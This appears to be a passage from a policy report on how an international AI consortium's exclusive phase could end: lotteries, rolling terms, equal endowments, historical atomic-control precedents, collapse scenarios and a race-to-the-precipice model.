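To choose the size of each step, the consortium would have to know how fast outside algorithms were improving, and current estimates vary too much for it to fix the steps years in advance. It could update the estimates using models that outsiders had recently trained. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting sudden accelerations from benchmark scores. In simulations with moderate noise, the method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the pace had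 not changed, so the consortium could use it to decide when to look more closely but not to set the limit automatically.

A rising limit would make the inspectors' job harder. Members would lawfully run larger training clusters and gain experience with them, which would shorten their breakout times while the monopoly still existed. Raising the limit in steps would also not reduce the consortium's lead. If the project had kept up the ordinary pace, outsiders would still be more than two years behind it at the last increase, and its weights would still be worth stealing.

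## Choosing an end date that members cannot plan around

Raising the limit in steps reduces what a member gains by being ready early, but each step still has a date that members can prepare for. A treaty could instead leave the end date open, so that nobody, including the officials running the consortium, would know when the exclusive phase would end.

### A constant chance of ending

Suppose that every month there is the same small chance, h, that the exclusive phase will end. However long it has already lasted, members can expect it to last another 1/h months on average, just as a person waiting to roll a six can always expect to need six more rolls. In the calendar model, expulsion costs a member its benefits for the x months that remain. With a constant chance of ending, 1/h takes the place of x, so a secret month pays only if

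v > q(b/h + K).

With the baseline numbers (v and b equal to 1, K equal to 20 and a 2% monthly chance of detection) and h at one in 60, the right side is 0.02 × (60 + 20) = 1.6. A month of secret cheating gains a member only 1, so it is not worthwhile. That will still be true a year or ten years later, because members will still expect another 60 months. Cheating becomes worthwhile only if they expect fewer than 30.

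Those 30 months are the same x* as under a fixed date. But a fixed ten-year agreement eventually reaches its last 30 months, while an agreement with a constant h has no last month for members to count back from. Dal Bó's volunteers behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts, cooperating more when a die decided the end of the game.

Governments could run such an ending as a monthly lottery. Each member would submit a whole number from 1 to 60 in a sealed message. Officials would open all the messages together, and the exclusive phase would end if the numbers added up to a multiple of 60. As long as one member chose its number at random and kept it secret, nobody could predict or steer the result. Finke grades seven kinds of terms for relaxing a limit on AI, none of them a lottery.

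The lottery would have to be slow enough to deter the members most tempted to cheat. A state that valued a month of head start as much as three months of membership would comply only if it expected the monopoly to last at least 130 more months, or almost 11 years.

A random end date would also work only if members expected one another to comply, so it makes lasting cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If all nine founding members in MacAskill's plan were cheating, inspectors would catch at least one of them in about 17% of months. If the first discovery ended the agreement, members could expect it to last about six months, and they would gain by cheating from the start.

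Adding a latest possible date would undo the lottery's benefit. Suppose the lottery can run for at most ten years. With n months to go before that limit, members expect the agreement to last another 60 × (1 − (59/60)^n) months, which falls below 30 when n is 41. Members then gain by cheating during the last 41 months, a longer period than under a fixed date, because the lottery may end the agreement before they receive all the remaining benefits. Members who foresaw this would treat month 79 as the end, then month 38, and would then gain by cheating from the first day. This reasoning takes three rounds, compared with four for a fixed ten-year term.

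### Conditions that members can see coming

Most proposals would end the restrictions when the world meets some condition, such as a scientific finding that AI can be developed safely. Nobody knows the end date when they sign the treaty, but members can watch the condition get closer. As it does, the chance of the restrictions ending rises, whereas in a lottery it would stay constant.

Suppose an expert panel reports every year on how far away the condition is. While the panel's estimate is ten years, the right side of the formula is 0.02 × (120 + 20) = 2.8, and members have no reason to cheat. When the estimate drops to two years, the right side falls to 0.88, and members gain by cheating. They can then use the panel's reports to time their cheating, much as they could use a fixed end date.

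Conditions that measure safety well may also give members the most warning. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders could lift their halt once alignment research has a "years-long track record" of solving problems, experts agree that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse are in place. They add that leaders may also want progress on unemployment and the concentration of power. All this would take years, so governments would have time to prepare. Finke rates progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's resilience, as the most accurate kind of condition, but does not grade conditions on how far ahead members could foresee that they would be met.

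Some members may also learn before others that the end is near. One possible condition in Finke's survey is a test in which paid testers try to make a capable model produce harmful output. A national laboratory that found a way to pass could keep quiet for a year, prepare, and then submit its model. Its government would expect 12 more months, which makes the right side 0.64, while the others still expected 60 and stayed honest. That government could end up further ahead than one that cheated under a fixed date, because nobody else would be preparing. Governments with scientists inside the consortium would have a similar advantage if they heard of a breakthrough before the rest.

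Some members could change the date as well as foresee it. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy a condition, whatever its purpose, and other people to try to keep the restrictions after AI is safe to develop. If the condition were a period without AI accidents, somebody who opposed reopening could cause one. If it required a particular state to join a global project, that state could delay the end by staying out. A member with this power could prepare in secret, block the condition until its programme was ready, and then stop objecting.

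Members could also meet a condition before AI was safe. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent a combined 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none made it produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

### Testing the proposed terms

Finke recommends a fixed five-year term for a treaty that limits training computation. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, subject to the members' agreement. If the members could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they knew what measures to take. Finke's version would impose the restrictions immediately and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later,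 when members would know more about how the restrictions affected safety research.

Finke warns that if developers prepared for a lapse, members might have to tighten the limits to compensate, which would make the treaty harder to enforce. How early secret work began would depend on what members expected to happen at the deadline. If they foresaw no deal on conditions and an even chance of an extension, they would expect the treaty to last another 12 months on average after the deadline, and they would gain by cheating from 18 months before it. If they got the extension, they would have only 24 months left, so they would gain by cheating throughout the extension. If they instead saw a 50% chance of a deal that would keep the treaty going for ten more years, a 25% chance of the extension and a 25% chance of termination, they would expect it to last another 66 months on average after the deadline,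 and they would not gain by cheating at any point before the deadline.

Forethought's draft treaty would start a five-year clock when AGI arrives. Until then, members have at least five years ahead of them unless the final deadline of 2045 is closer, so secret work is not worthwhile in the baseline case. Once the expert committee declares that AGI exists, every member knows the end date. Cheating becomes worthwhile 30 months later, and two rounds of members anticipating each other's cheating bring it forward to the day of the declaration. Members could then treat the declaration itself as the end and start watching for signs of it. This assumes that they expect the monopoly to lapse. If they were confident that the permanent arrangements would preserve it, the date would matter much less.

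The draft does not specify who would appoint the committee. Appointments are not on the draft's list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably make them alone. Amending the treaty to postpone the deadline would be a major decision, which the United States could block. The United States would therefore have the most influence over when the countdown began and whether the deadline could be postponed, and it is probably the member with the most use for a head start.

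Article XV of the online version of MIRI's draft treaty, *If Anyone Builds It*, gives the treaty unlimited duration, though a state could withdraw with a year's notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. If members expected the treaty to last 30 years, the right side of the formula would be 7.6 and secret work would be far from worthwhile. But treaties of unlimited duration do end. The United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had no time limit, in 2002. In 2019 it left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, citing Russian violations.

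Deterring cheating therefore depends on how long members expect the treaty to last, whatever its text says. A treaty with no end date that a member might leave next year gives little more protection than a one-year treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement may not last as long as necessary. They foresee that leaders might have to weigh the danger of someone else's secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

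A treaty with no clause on ending is harder to leave, at least legally. MAGIC has neither an end date nor an exit clause. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a state cannot withdraw from such a treaty unless the members intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. The members can agree to end the treaty together, and a state can sometimes leave by citing a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks one likely change of this kind would be an outside state gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. A treaty that held everyone in until then would give members a long time horizon. But Finke rates such treaties low on preserving sovereignty and thinks that a state with no acceptable way out is more likely to break the rules.

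As a compromise, members could agree on a rolling five-year term, extended by a month every month until one of them objected. While the extensions continued, x would stay at 60 and no member would gain by cheating. After an objection, the last five years would run like any fixed term, and secret work would become worthwhile in the final 30 months. If members did not reason further back than that, they would have 30 months to negotiate a successor agreement before anyone gained by cheating. A rolling term of less than 30 months would not deter cheating even while it was being extended.

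From the end of 1934, the Washington naval treaty worked like a rolling two-year term, since it would continue until two years after a member gave notice. Japan's experience also suggests that a member that intends to object has an advantage. Japanese designers had been working on the Yamato's guns for eight months when Japan gave notice.

### Why governments prefer a date

Governments often limit how long they will cooperate. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) found that most treaties in a random sample have finite terms, including more than 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. Onderco, in *Networked Nonproliferation*, cites Koremenos's earlier work to put the share for security treaties at about half, with an average term of five years.

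Governments agree to finite terms mainly because they are uncertain about who will gain. According to *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005), they use such terms more when the future is less predictable and when they are more averse to risk, and less when the terms are more costly. Koremenos's later essay, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), describes how she tested this on 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004. Separate groups of researchers coded the problems that states faced and the terms they chose, so that knowing one would not influence judgements about the other.

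Koremenos gives the example of the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which set export quotas to raise and stabilize coffee prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. A limited term made a deal possible because each side could accept the quotas for a few years. Later agreements changed the quotas, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in 1962 to 30.8% in 1983. She argues that the limited term made the commitment more credible, since every member had an interest in keeping to it while it lasted.

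Members of a consortium would face at least as much uncertainty, so her findings suggest that they would want a limited term too. The findings are much weaker evidence that such a term would be safe, because exporting too much coffee in the last month of an agreement gained a country some extra sales, whereas a country that trained a forbidden model in the last month of a consortium might keep its lead for years. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* also argues that the existing legal and institutional setting significantly affects the terms states choose, so uncertainty may not be the whole explanation.

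The Non-Proliferation Treaty is closer to the AI case. The United States proposed an indefinite treaty in 1965, but its European allies objected. Onderco quotes an Italian delegate who warned against putting future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst. West Germany worried that its industry would fall behind in nuclear technology and preferred a term of five to ten years. Italy proposed a term that would renew automatically, with an easy exit at the end, but the Soviet Union objected to the exit, and the negotiators settled on a 25-year term. By 1995 the allies no longer opposed an indefinite treaty, partly because the United States had given them military help and security guarantees. A limited first term may have been necessary to get them to join.

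In 1995, the alternatives to extending the treaty indefinitely included two kinds of rolling extension. Under a green-light extension, the treaty would enter each new period only if members voted to continue, while under a red-light extension it would continue unless they voted to stop.

Repeated renewals can deter cheating even when members think each renewal is unlikely. Suppose a consortium runs for five years at a time and members put the chance of renewal at r for every vote. On the eve of a vote, they expect the consortium to last another 60r/(1 − r) months on average. If r is one in three, that is 30 months, which is enough to deter cheating. With two-year periods, r would have to be about 56% to reach 30 months. But this works only if members vote at the last moment. If they vote three years early to leave time for a successor, a failed vote gives them a known end date three years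 away and a reason to cheat before it.

The table compares these terms in the baseline case, leaving aside the reasoning that moves the end backwards.

| Term | Time members expect to have left | When secret work pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ten years | Known to the month | Last 30 months | Members can count back from the end |
| Five years with a possible two-year extension | Depends on hopes of a deal | Last 18 months, if a deal is unlikely and the chance of an extension is even | The extension is too short to deter cheating |
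| Five years after a declaration of AGI | At least 60 months until the declaration, if 2045 is far enough off | From 30 months after the declaration | Members can see the declaration coming, and one may control it |
| Unlimited | Depends on trust | Only if members expect fewer than 30 months | One major member can end it by leaving |
| Rolling five years | 60 months until somebody objects | From 30 months after the objection | The objector knows first |
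| Five-year periods renewed by a late vote | At least 30 months if the chance of renewal is one in three or more | Shortly before a vote, if the chance is lower | A failed vote leaves no time for a successor |
| Monthly lottery at one in 60 | Always 60 months | Never | The end may come before AI is safe |

### What an uncertain end would cost

Hiding the date could encourage governments to prepare early for the end of the monopoly. A government that needs 12 months to prepare a national programme can wait until the last year if it knows the end date. Under a lottery, it must either stay ready throughout or risk being a year behind when development reopens. If h, the monthly chance of ending, is one in 60, it would pay for 60 months of readiness on average instead of 12. Much of this preparation could be lawful, but it would shorten members' breakout times throughout the agreement. A government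 might still consider the cost worthwhile, as countries pay for armies in peacetime.

If the monopoly ended immediately after the draw, inspectors and companies would have no time to adjust. If it ended a year later, everyone would know the date, and members would benefit from secret work throughout that year. A delay of a few weeks would limit both problems, since it would leave some time to adjust and a few weeks of cheating would produce only a small head start.

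Investors would face a similar difficulty. A company planning a chip factory that takes three years to build would face about a 45% chance that the monopoly would end before the factory opened. It might build less, which would shrink the jump in capability when the monopoly ended but also leave the consortium with fewer chips. Under Forethought's plan, countries and companies would also buy shares in the project in stages, and they would find the shares hard to value without knowing how long the monopoly would last.

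Some governments might refuse to join. Koremenos notes that states may not commit if they expect changing circumstances to alter what they gain, and a lottery gives them no set date to ask for better terms. A longer expected future can also do harm when power is shifting. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) studies a game in which players repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changes. In the model, the overall outcome is less efficient when play is more likely to continue, because players cannot credibly promise to be fair once they have grown stronger. Tingley reports experimental support for this. A member that expected to lose power within the consortium might therefore prefer a short agreement. Members would also have reason to bargain harder over the initial terms of a long one, which could delay it.

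The most serious drawback is that the monopoly might end too early by chance. With h at one in 60, a third of such agreements would end within two years and half within three and a half years. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might not leave enough time to solve alignment. They prefer an agreement that permits a long halt, which leaders can shorten if they later decide they need less time.

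A guaranteed minimum would reduce this danger without weakening deterrence. Suppose the lottery starts only after five years and h is then one in 40. Members always expect at least 40 more months, so cheating is never worthwhile in the baseline case. If researchers needed seven years to make AI safe, the monopoly would have a 46% chance of ending too soon, compared with 76% under the plain lottery.

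The treaty could start the lottery only after the experts certify that a safety condition has been met, which would remove the remaining risk apart from mistakes by the experts. Members could still watch the condition approach, but this would no longer tell them when development would reopen. But at a monthly chance of one in 40, the wait would average more than three years after AI had become safe to develop, and everyone would lose the benefits in the meantime. Better inspection would shorten the wait. If the monthly chance of detection rose from 2% to 4%, members would need to expect only five more months, and a lottery at one in ten would be slow enough.

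Members might still cancel the lottery once the experts had given their approval. If members expected this, the approval date would become the real end date and they would prepare for it. Requiring a unanimous vote to cancel the lottery would help, since any member behind in its preparations would have a reason to refuse.

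## Giving every member equal capability at the end

A lottery deters cheating by hiding the date on which a head start would become useful. Members could instead keep a known date and reduce the value of a head start through an equal endowment, which gives every member the same capability at the sunset. A government that had worked in secret for two years would then see its rivals receive most of the capability it had built.

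### What an equal endowment does to the calendar

In the calendar model's baseline case, secret work is never worthwhile if v, the value of a month of head start, falls from 1 to 0.4. The endowment would therefore have to remove at least 60% of that value. If members expected a large jump in capability at the sunset and v had risen to 1.5, it would have to remove 73%.

These figures assume that members trust the promise. If the endowment would lower v to 0.2 but a cancelled handover would leave v at 1, members would have a reason to cheat unless they thought the handover was at least 75% likely.

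The endowment can also work as a penalty if the treaty denies it to any member caught cheating. An endowment worth 30 months of membership would raise the lasting penalty K from 20 to 50, and secret work would never be worthwhile even if v stayed at 1. The threat doesn't shrink as the sunset approaches, because the endowment arrives after the last month. It is also more credible than a trade ban, because members that refuse a cheat its copy of the models keep an advantage over it. But the excluded government would be behind, resentful and free to race.

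Members would also disagree more about when the monopoly should end. A small member that expects to be given a frontier model might want an early end, and the United States, which would give away the most, might want a late one.

### What the consortium could hand over

The table lists five things that members might receive. Its assessments are original reasoning, since no consortium has tried any of them.

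| Handover | Effect on a secret programme | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | It gains only if its own model is better than the consortium's | Nobody can take a copy back |
| Training methods | Its private research loses most of its value | Hidden chips become more useful |
| Computing quotas | Its hidden chips give a smaller lead | The country that hosts the chips can seize them |
| Trained staff | Its experienced team is less of an advantage | Training takes years, and people choose where they work |
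| Access without weights | It has less to offer while the service runs | The operator can cut a member off |

A member with 100,000 hidden chips and poor methods can do little with them, but the chips become far more valuable once the consortium shares its methods. Handing over models and methods without computing power would therefore discourage secret research but encourage secret stockpiling of chips. Inspectors might still prefer this, because they can track chips more easily than research.

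### The 1946 plan to spread atomic plants

The closest precedent dates from the short period when only the United States had atomic bombs. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. A panel of consultants led by David Lilienthal, a senior American official, wrote it for Dean Acheson's committee. The Authority would own the uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material, and would have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Countries could run safer reactors under licence.

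The consultants assumed that a government could seize any plant on its own soil, and that a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token". As protection, they proposed placing similar plants and stockpiles in other countries. If one nation seized those on its territory, the others could use those on theirs, so the seizure "need not place them at a disadvantage". In 1947, a majority of the UN commission that took up the plan agreed that the treaty itself should set the principles for locating plants, since their location affected every member's security.

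The consultants also explained that imbalance leads to secrecy because, while all the important plants were American, other countries could rely only on American goodwill or on "secret atomic enterprises of their own". A consortium member that expected to be far behind when the monopoly ended would face the same choice.

Under the plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, equality would have taken years to arrive, because knowledge can spread quickly but plants take time to build. The consultants guessed that sharing theory might shorten a rival's programme by a year or so, or not at all, because nobody could pass on practical skill in the same way. Until the Authority had built plants abroad, the United States would keep its advantage if the plan broke down. The consultants meant this to reassure Americans, but Soviet leaders could see it as a threat. The Soviet Union wanted the United States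 to agree to destroy its bombs before international control began, and the Americans refused to give them up until the safeguards worked. Members of a consortium that promised equality only on the last day could have a similar dispute about who would give up their advantage first.

The panel also relied on the Authority to "denature" reactor fuel, which meant contaminating it so that it could not readily be used in a bomb. A quarter of a century later, nobody had shown that this worked in practice. An endowment that depended on new ways of locking model weights would run the same kind of risk.

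### Baruch's reliance on punishment

Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the American proposal, described it to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the idea of spreading dangerous plants around the world but made "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" central. None of the Security Council's five permanent members would be able to veto the punishment of a country that broke the agreement. Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

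Secret work is deterred when qK ≥ v. Baruch wanted to raise K, the penalty, while spreading the plants lowers v, the advantage a cheat can win. Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues all opposed sanctions and regarded their plan mainly as a warning system. Enforcement would have depended on openness and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch thought the warning might come only three months to a year before a bomb.

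Neither approach was tried. In 1946, Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". The Soviet Union opposed both that clause and international ownership. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues that describes the Soviet objection as a refusal to let the United States preserve its dominance unfairly. But Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether spreading the plants would have worked. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the UN commission's talks ended that year.

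Even if the design was sound for atomic weapons, it may suit AI less well. A country with a tenth as many bombs as its rival may still be able to deter an attack, so each country needed only enough plants to respond. Nobody knows whether a tenth of a rival's computing power would be enough to deter one. Seizing a data centre could also give a country an advantage much faster than seizing a reactor, leaving the other members less time to respond.

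### Dividing computing power, weights and switches

MacAskill's plan for Forethought similarly aims to stop the United States from taking over the project by placing half of the computing power in other founding countries. If those eight countries divided their half equally, each would have about 6% of the total, and the United States would have eight times as much as any of them. They could match it only by pooling their shares. A separate agreement to do so, signed before the project began, would make the balance more believable.

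If any leader could use the kill switches alone, the American president could seize the data centres in the United States, disconnect their switches, and still shut down the other members' data centres. If each of nine governments had a 1% chance a year of using its switch by mistake or as a threat, the project would face about a 9% chance of a shutdown every year. Requiring five founders to act together would reduce both dangers but slow the response to a seizure. A switch is useful only if the host's engineers cannot disable it first, so the founders would need to test theirs regularly and accept the lost computing time.

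Decrypting the divided weights would take the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could not decrypt them alone, but any six of the other founders could do so without it if they had a complete encrypted copy. Any four founders could block decryption, even if the treaty required it at the sunset.

Encryption protects a stored file better than a model in use. The chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, so the host might be able to copy them then unless the hardware prevented it. The plan also doesn't divide know-how among the members. The project would hire one or more companies, and MacAskill's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all American or American-owned. A government that controlled such a company's staff and half of the project's computing power could repeat the last training run in about twice the time, unless the switches worked.

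These measures mainly address a seizure during the monopoly, but members could adapt them to guarantee an endowment. Each founder could store a complete encrypted copy in its own territory from the start, and would then need only the other founders' parts of the key when the monopoly ended. No member could then stop the handover by refusing to send a file. However, storing a copy would shorten a founder's breakout time if that founder ever obtained the key.

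### Two members with the same model

Equal models don't give members equal power if their chips, energy supply and industry differ. For example, two members could leave the consortium with the same weights and training methods, but the larger could have 1,000,000 H100s and the smaller 100,000.

If each running copy of the model needs ten chips, the larger member can run 100,000 copies at once and the smaller only 10,000. At the cautious rate used earlier, the larger member could also train a new model with 10^28 FLOP in 289 days, while the smaller would need almost eight years. In 289 days the smaller member could train a model with only a tenth as much computation. On Ho and colleagues' scale, that model would be about 0.4 points worse, a gap of roughly 40% of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

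A tenfold gap in computing power equals about ten months of progress if effective compute grows 15x a year, as in the earlier baseline. Without shared weights and methods, outsiders could have been 2.3 years behind the consortium's own models. Sharing would remove that gap, but the ten-month gap would remain, and it is longer than Finke's seven-month estimate of the American lead over China.

The remaining gap could then grow. Suppose the larger member doubles the efficiency of its algorithms in the first three months and the smaller member takes six, which assumes that ten times as many chips only double the pace of research. The next doubling might take longer because good ideas become harder to find, or less time because better AI speeds up the research. The table shows the result after a year.

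| Time needed for each further doubling | Larger member's algorithms | Smaller member's algorithms | Total gap, including chips | Months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% longer than the last | 9x better | 3.6x better | 26x | 14 |
| The same | 16x better | 4x better | 40x | 16 |
| 20% shorter than the last | 150x better | 5x better | 300x | 25 |

The last case cannot continue for long, because the larger member's doubling time would fall to zero after 15 months. Chip shortages or slow experiments would slow its growth before then, though nobody knows when. The gap would also close if the smaller member could copy its rival's discoveries.

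If AI strongly accelerated AI research, as in the last case, even members with equal chips could end up with unequal capability. If one had its data centre ready a month before an otherwise identical rival, its algorithms would be about 1.3x better than the rival's when the rival started, and 2.5x better a year after the first member started. Giving every member the same models would therefore leave v well above zero, and members would still have a reason to prepare early.

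Sharing computing power as well would be expensive but possible. To equalise their stocks, the larger member would have to give the smaller one 450,000 chips, worth about $14 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. The smaller member would need about 630 megawatts to run them. The transfer would make the two members equal for a day or a month, but the one with the stronger chip industry could soon pull ahead again.

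### The danger of sharing the weights

Each additional copy of the weights gives thieves another target. If every holder had a 5% chance a year of having its copy stolen, a single holder would suffer a theft about once in 20 years. With nine holders, the chance of at least one theft would be 37% a year, and with 50 it would be 92%.

Forethought's draft treaty defines a secure model as one that nobody can steal, even with a state-level cyberattack, or realistically make unsafe. A government with the full weights could train the model further and might remove its safeguards. Unless researchers find a way to make safeguards permanent, giving every member the weights would make the model's security depend on each of their governments.

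The consortium could hand over a weaker model or remove dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help design biological weapons. But members could still gain by secretly developing whatever the consortium held back, and those abilities would probably be the most dangerous ones. Giving members access to the model without its weights avoids much of this problem because the operator can refuse harmful requests and watch for misuse. However, governments that feared losing access would still want a programme of their own.

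### Why the largest contributor might refuse

Under MacAskill's plan, founders would invest in proportion to their equity. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. If members split that cost by equity, the United States would pay $520 billion and the other founders would pay an average of about $19 billion each. An equal endowment would give all nine founders the same model, although the United States had paid about 28 times as much as the average partner.

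If the project shared a model with every member, the United States would still have the model but would lose its lead. MacAskill argues that the United States would join partly because the project would let it entrench its dominance in AI. A promise of equality at the end would weaken that reason to join. With 52% of the votes, the United States could also block any later release of the weights.

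The other founders would therefore need to secure the endowment before they signed, because once they had committed their chips and money, they could no longer threaten to stay out. They would have some bargaining power, since four of them are important to the supply of chips. MacAskill suggests that a small group of democracies agree on common terms before approaching the United States.

### Equal shares, proportional shares and common access

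Shares based on contribution would be easier for the United States to accept than equal shares. They could also give governments a lawful way to prepare, because money spent on the project would bring a larger share at the end. But they would preserve the largest member's lead, which would give the members that feared it most the strongest reason to hedge. They would also lead to arguments about what counts as a contribution. Intelsat based votes on use of the system, and MacAskill and Hadshar report that counting long-distance calls within the United States increased the American share.

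Under common access, nobody would own the models. A permanent international service could run them for all members on equal terms, or the consortium could publish the weights. Publication would remove any reason to steal the weights, but it would also give them to criminals and hostile governments, and it could not be reversed. A common service would be safer than publication for as long as the service lasted.

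The 1946 plan included a version of this idea. The Authority would keep ownership of its nuclear material and lease a denatured form to countries for peaceful use. The lease would give inspectors the right to visit the reactors that used the material. A consortium could similarly offer its models only to governments that let inspectors check their data centres, so that some monitoring would continue after the exclusive right expired.

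| Rule | Main attraction | Effect on early preparation | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Small members don't fall far behind | Lowers v most if it includes computing power | The United States may refuse |
| Shares by contribution | Large contributors are more likely to join | Rewards open investment but leaves small members afraid | The leader keeps its lead |
| Common service | Members can use the best models without holding weights | Lowers v while members trust the operator | A host or operator could cut members off |
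| Published weights | No member can withhold them | Removes the reason to steal them | Dangerous abilities spread to everyone |

Members could combine these rules. Intelsat divided votes and profits unequally but shared its technology freely. The 1946 consultants likewise wanted a strategic balance of plants, with each nation's contributions and benefits "justly apportioned". An AI consortium could pay profits according to investment, share training methods equally, and run its most dangerous models only as a common service. The United States would earn the most, and its partners would have less reason to build secret national programmes.

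An agreement among the members would still leave other countries behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a warning by Emery-Xu and colleagues that a club of advanced states could widen the division between rich and poor countries. MacAskill would reserve 10% of the equity for countries that obey the compute threshold, split half equally and half by population. That would give them income but no models or chips of their own. A powerful country outside the consortium would therefore still have reason to prepare for the sunset, and members that saw this would want more than an equal share.

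## Preparing for withdrawal and outright collapse

An equal endowment helps only if the members are still cooperating when it is due. A consortium could collapse years earlier, with no handover and no inspectors, so its members would need a plan for collapse from the start.

### Five ways a consortium could break up

The table lists five events that could end the project. The estimates are this report's own and use the breakout times and chip figures from earlier sections.

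| Event | What spreads | How fast | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great power leaves | Its own chips and staff, with the methods they know | About two months to a run of 10^27 FLOP, if it has a million chips | The notice period, if it respects one |
| A non-member catches up | Little at first, then members' chips and staff return to national work | Years, then months once the outsider starts to build | New data centres and chip orders |
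| Inspectors prove a breach | Willingness to race | Weeks | Earlier suspicions |
| Thieves copy the weights | The complete model | Hours | Possibly none |
| A host seizes the data centres | Chips, and any model running on them | Days | Disputes over who controls the sites |

The departure of a small member would probably not end the agreement. North Korea is the only state that has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nobody followed it. The League of Nations, by contrast, lost Germany, Italy, Japan and several other members in the decade before the Second World War. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, describes the League's failure as one of international law's darkest episodes.

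If the United States left MacAskill's project, it would keep half of the computing power and probably most of the researchers. The other eight founders could decrypt the latest model if they held a full copy, but they would have to assemble a new team to improve it.

An outsider would take much longer to break the agreement. Scher and colleagues guess that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would reach their level in a couple of years. MIRI expects outsiders' stock of chips to shrink as the chips wear out and members refuse to sell more. But it warns that even a few researchers moving to a non-member country could speed up that country's programme disproportionately.

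Better algorithms could also make up for scarce chips. An outsider with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP today. If its algorithms improved threefold every year, then after three years it could get the same result in about three and a half months.

A proven breach could free members from their obligations sooner than any notice period would. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may suspend its own obligations if another party's serious breach radically changes the position of every party. A secret frontier training run might well be such a breach. MIRI thinks that states with their own computing hardware may then abandon the agreement and join the race, unless they are certain that somebody can stop the offender.

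Theft is the fastest route. If each copy of a model runs on ten H100s, as in the earlier example, its weights take up at most 800 gigabytes, the chips' combined memory. A one-gigabit internet connection could transfer them in under two hours. The thieves would still need many chips to use the model widely, and they would not get the staff or the training methods. But members would have less reason to obey the rules, since doing so could no longer keep the model from a rival.

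A host that seized its data centres would gain the chips immediately and might copy a model while it was running. It could also stop foreign staff from leaving. If their kill switches failed, the other members would have to rebuild elsewhere from whatever they had stored, while the host carried on.

### Why the race that followed would be dangerous

After a collapse, members would all start racing on the same day, from unequal positions and without inspectors, and some would not have prepared at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would leave less time to solve alignment and draw resources away from safety research. Racing would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety.

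*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and µ, and each chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

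A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, and that all n teams choose the same safety level, s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

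se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is larger than en. More teams and more enmity raise the risk, while a higher µ lowers it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses all three formulas with e = 1.

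| Importance of skill (µ) | Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

A collapse would turn one developer into several, and in this table the risk rises every time the number of teams goes from two to five. But the risk can fall when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

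In the table, knowing more never makes teams safer, so ending inspections would seem to make a race less dangerous. But less hostile teams can be safer if they know each other's skill, though only if skill matters little. For example, with two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the risk is 67% when the teams know each other's skill and 78% when each knows only its own.

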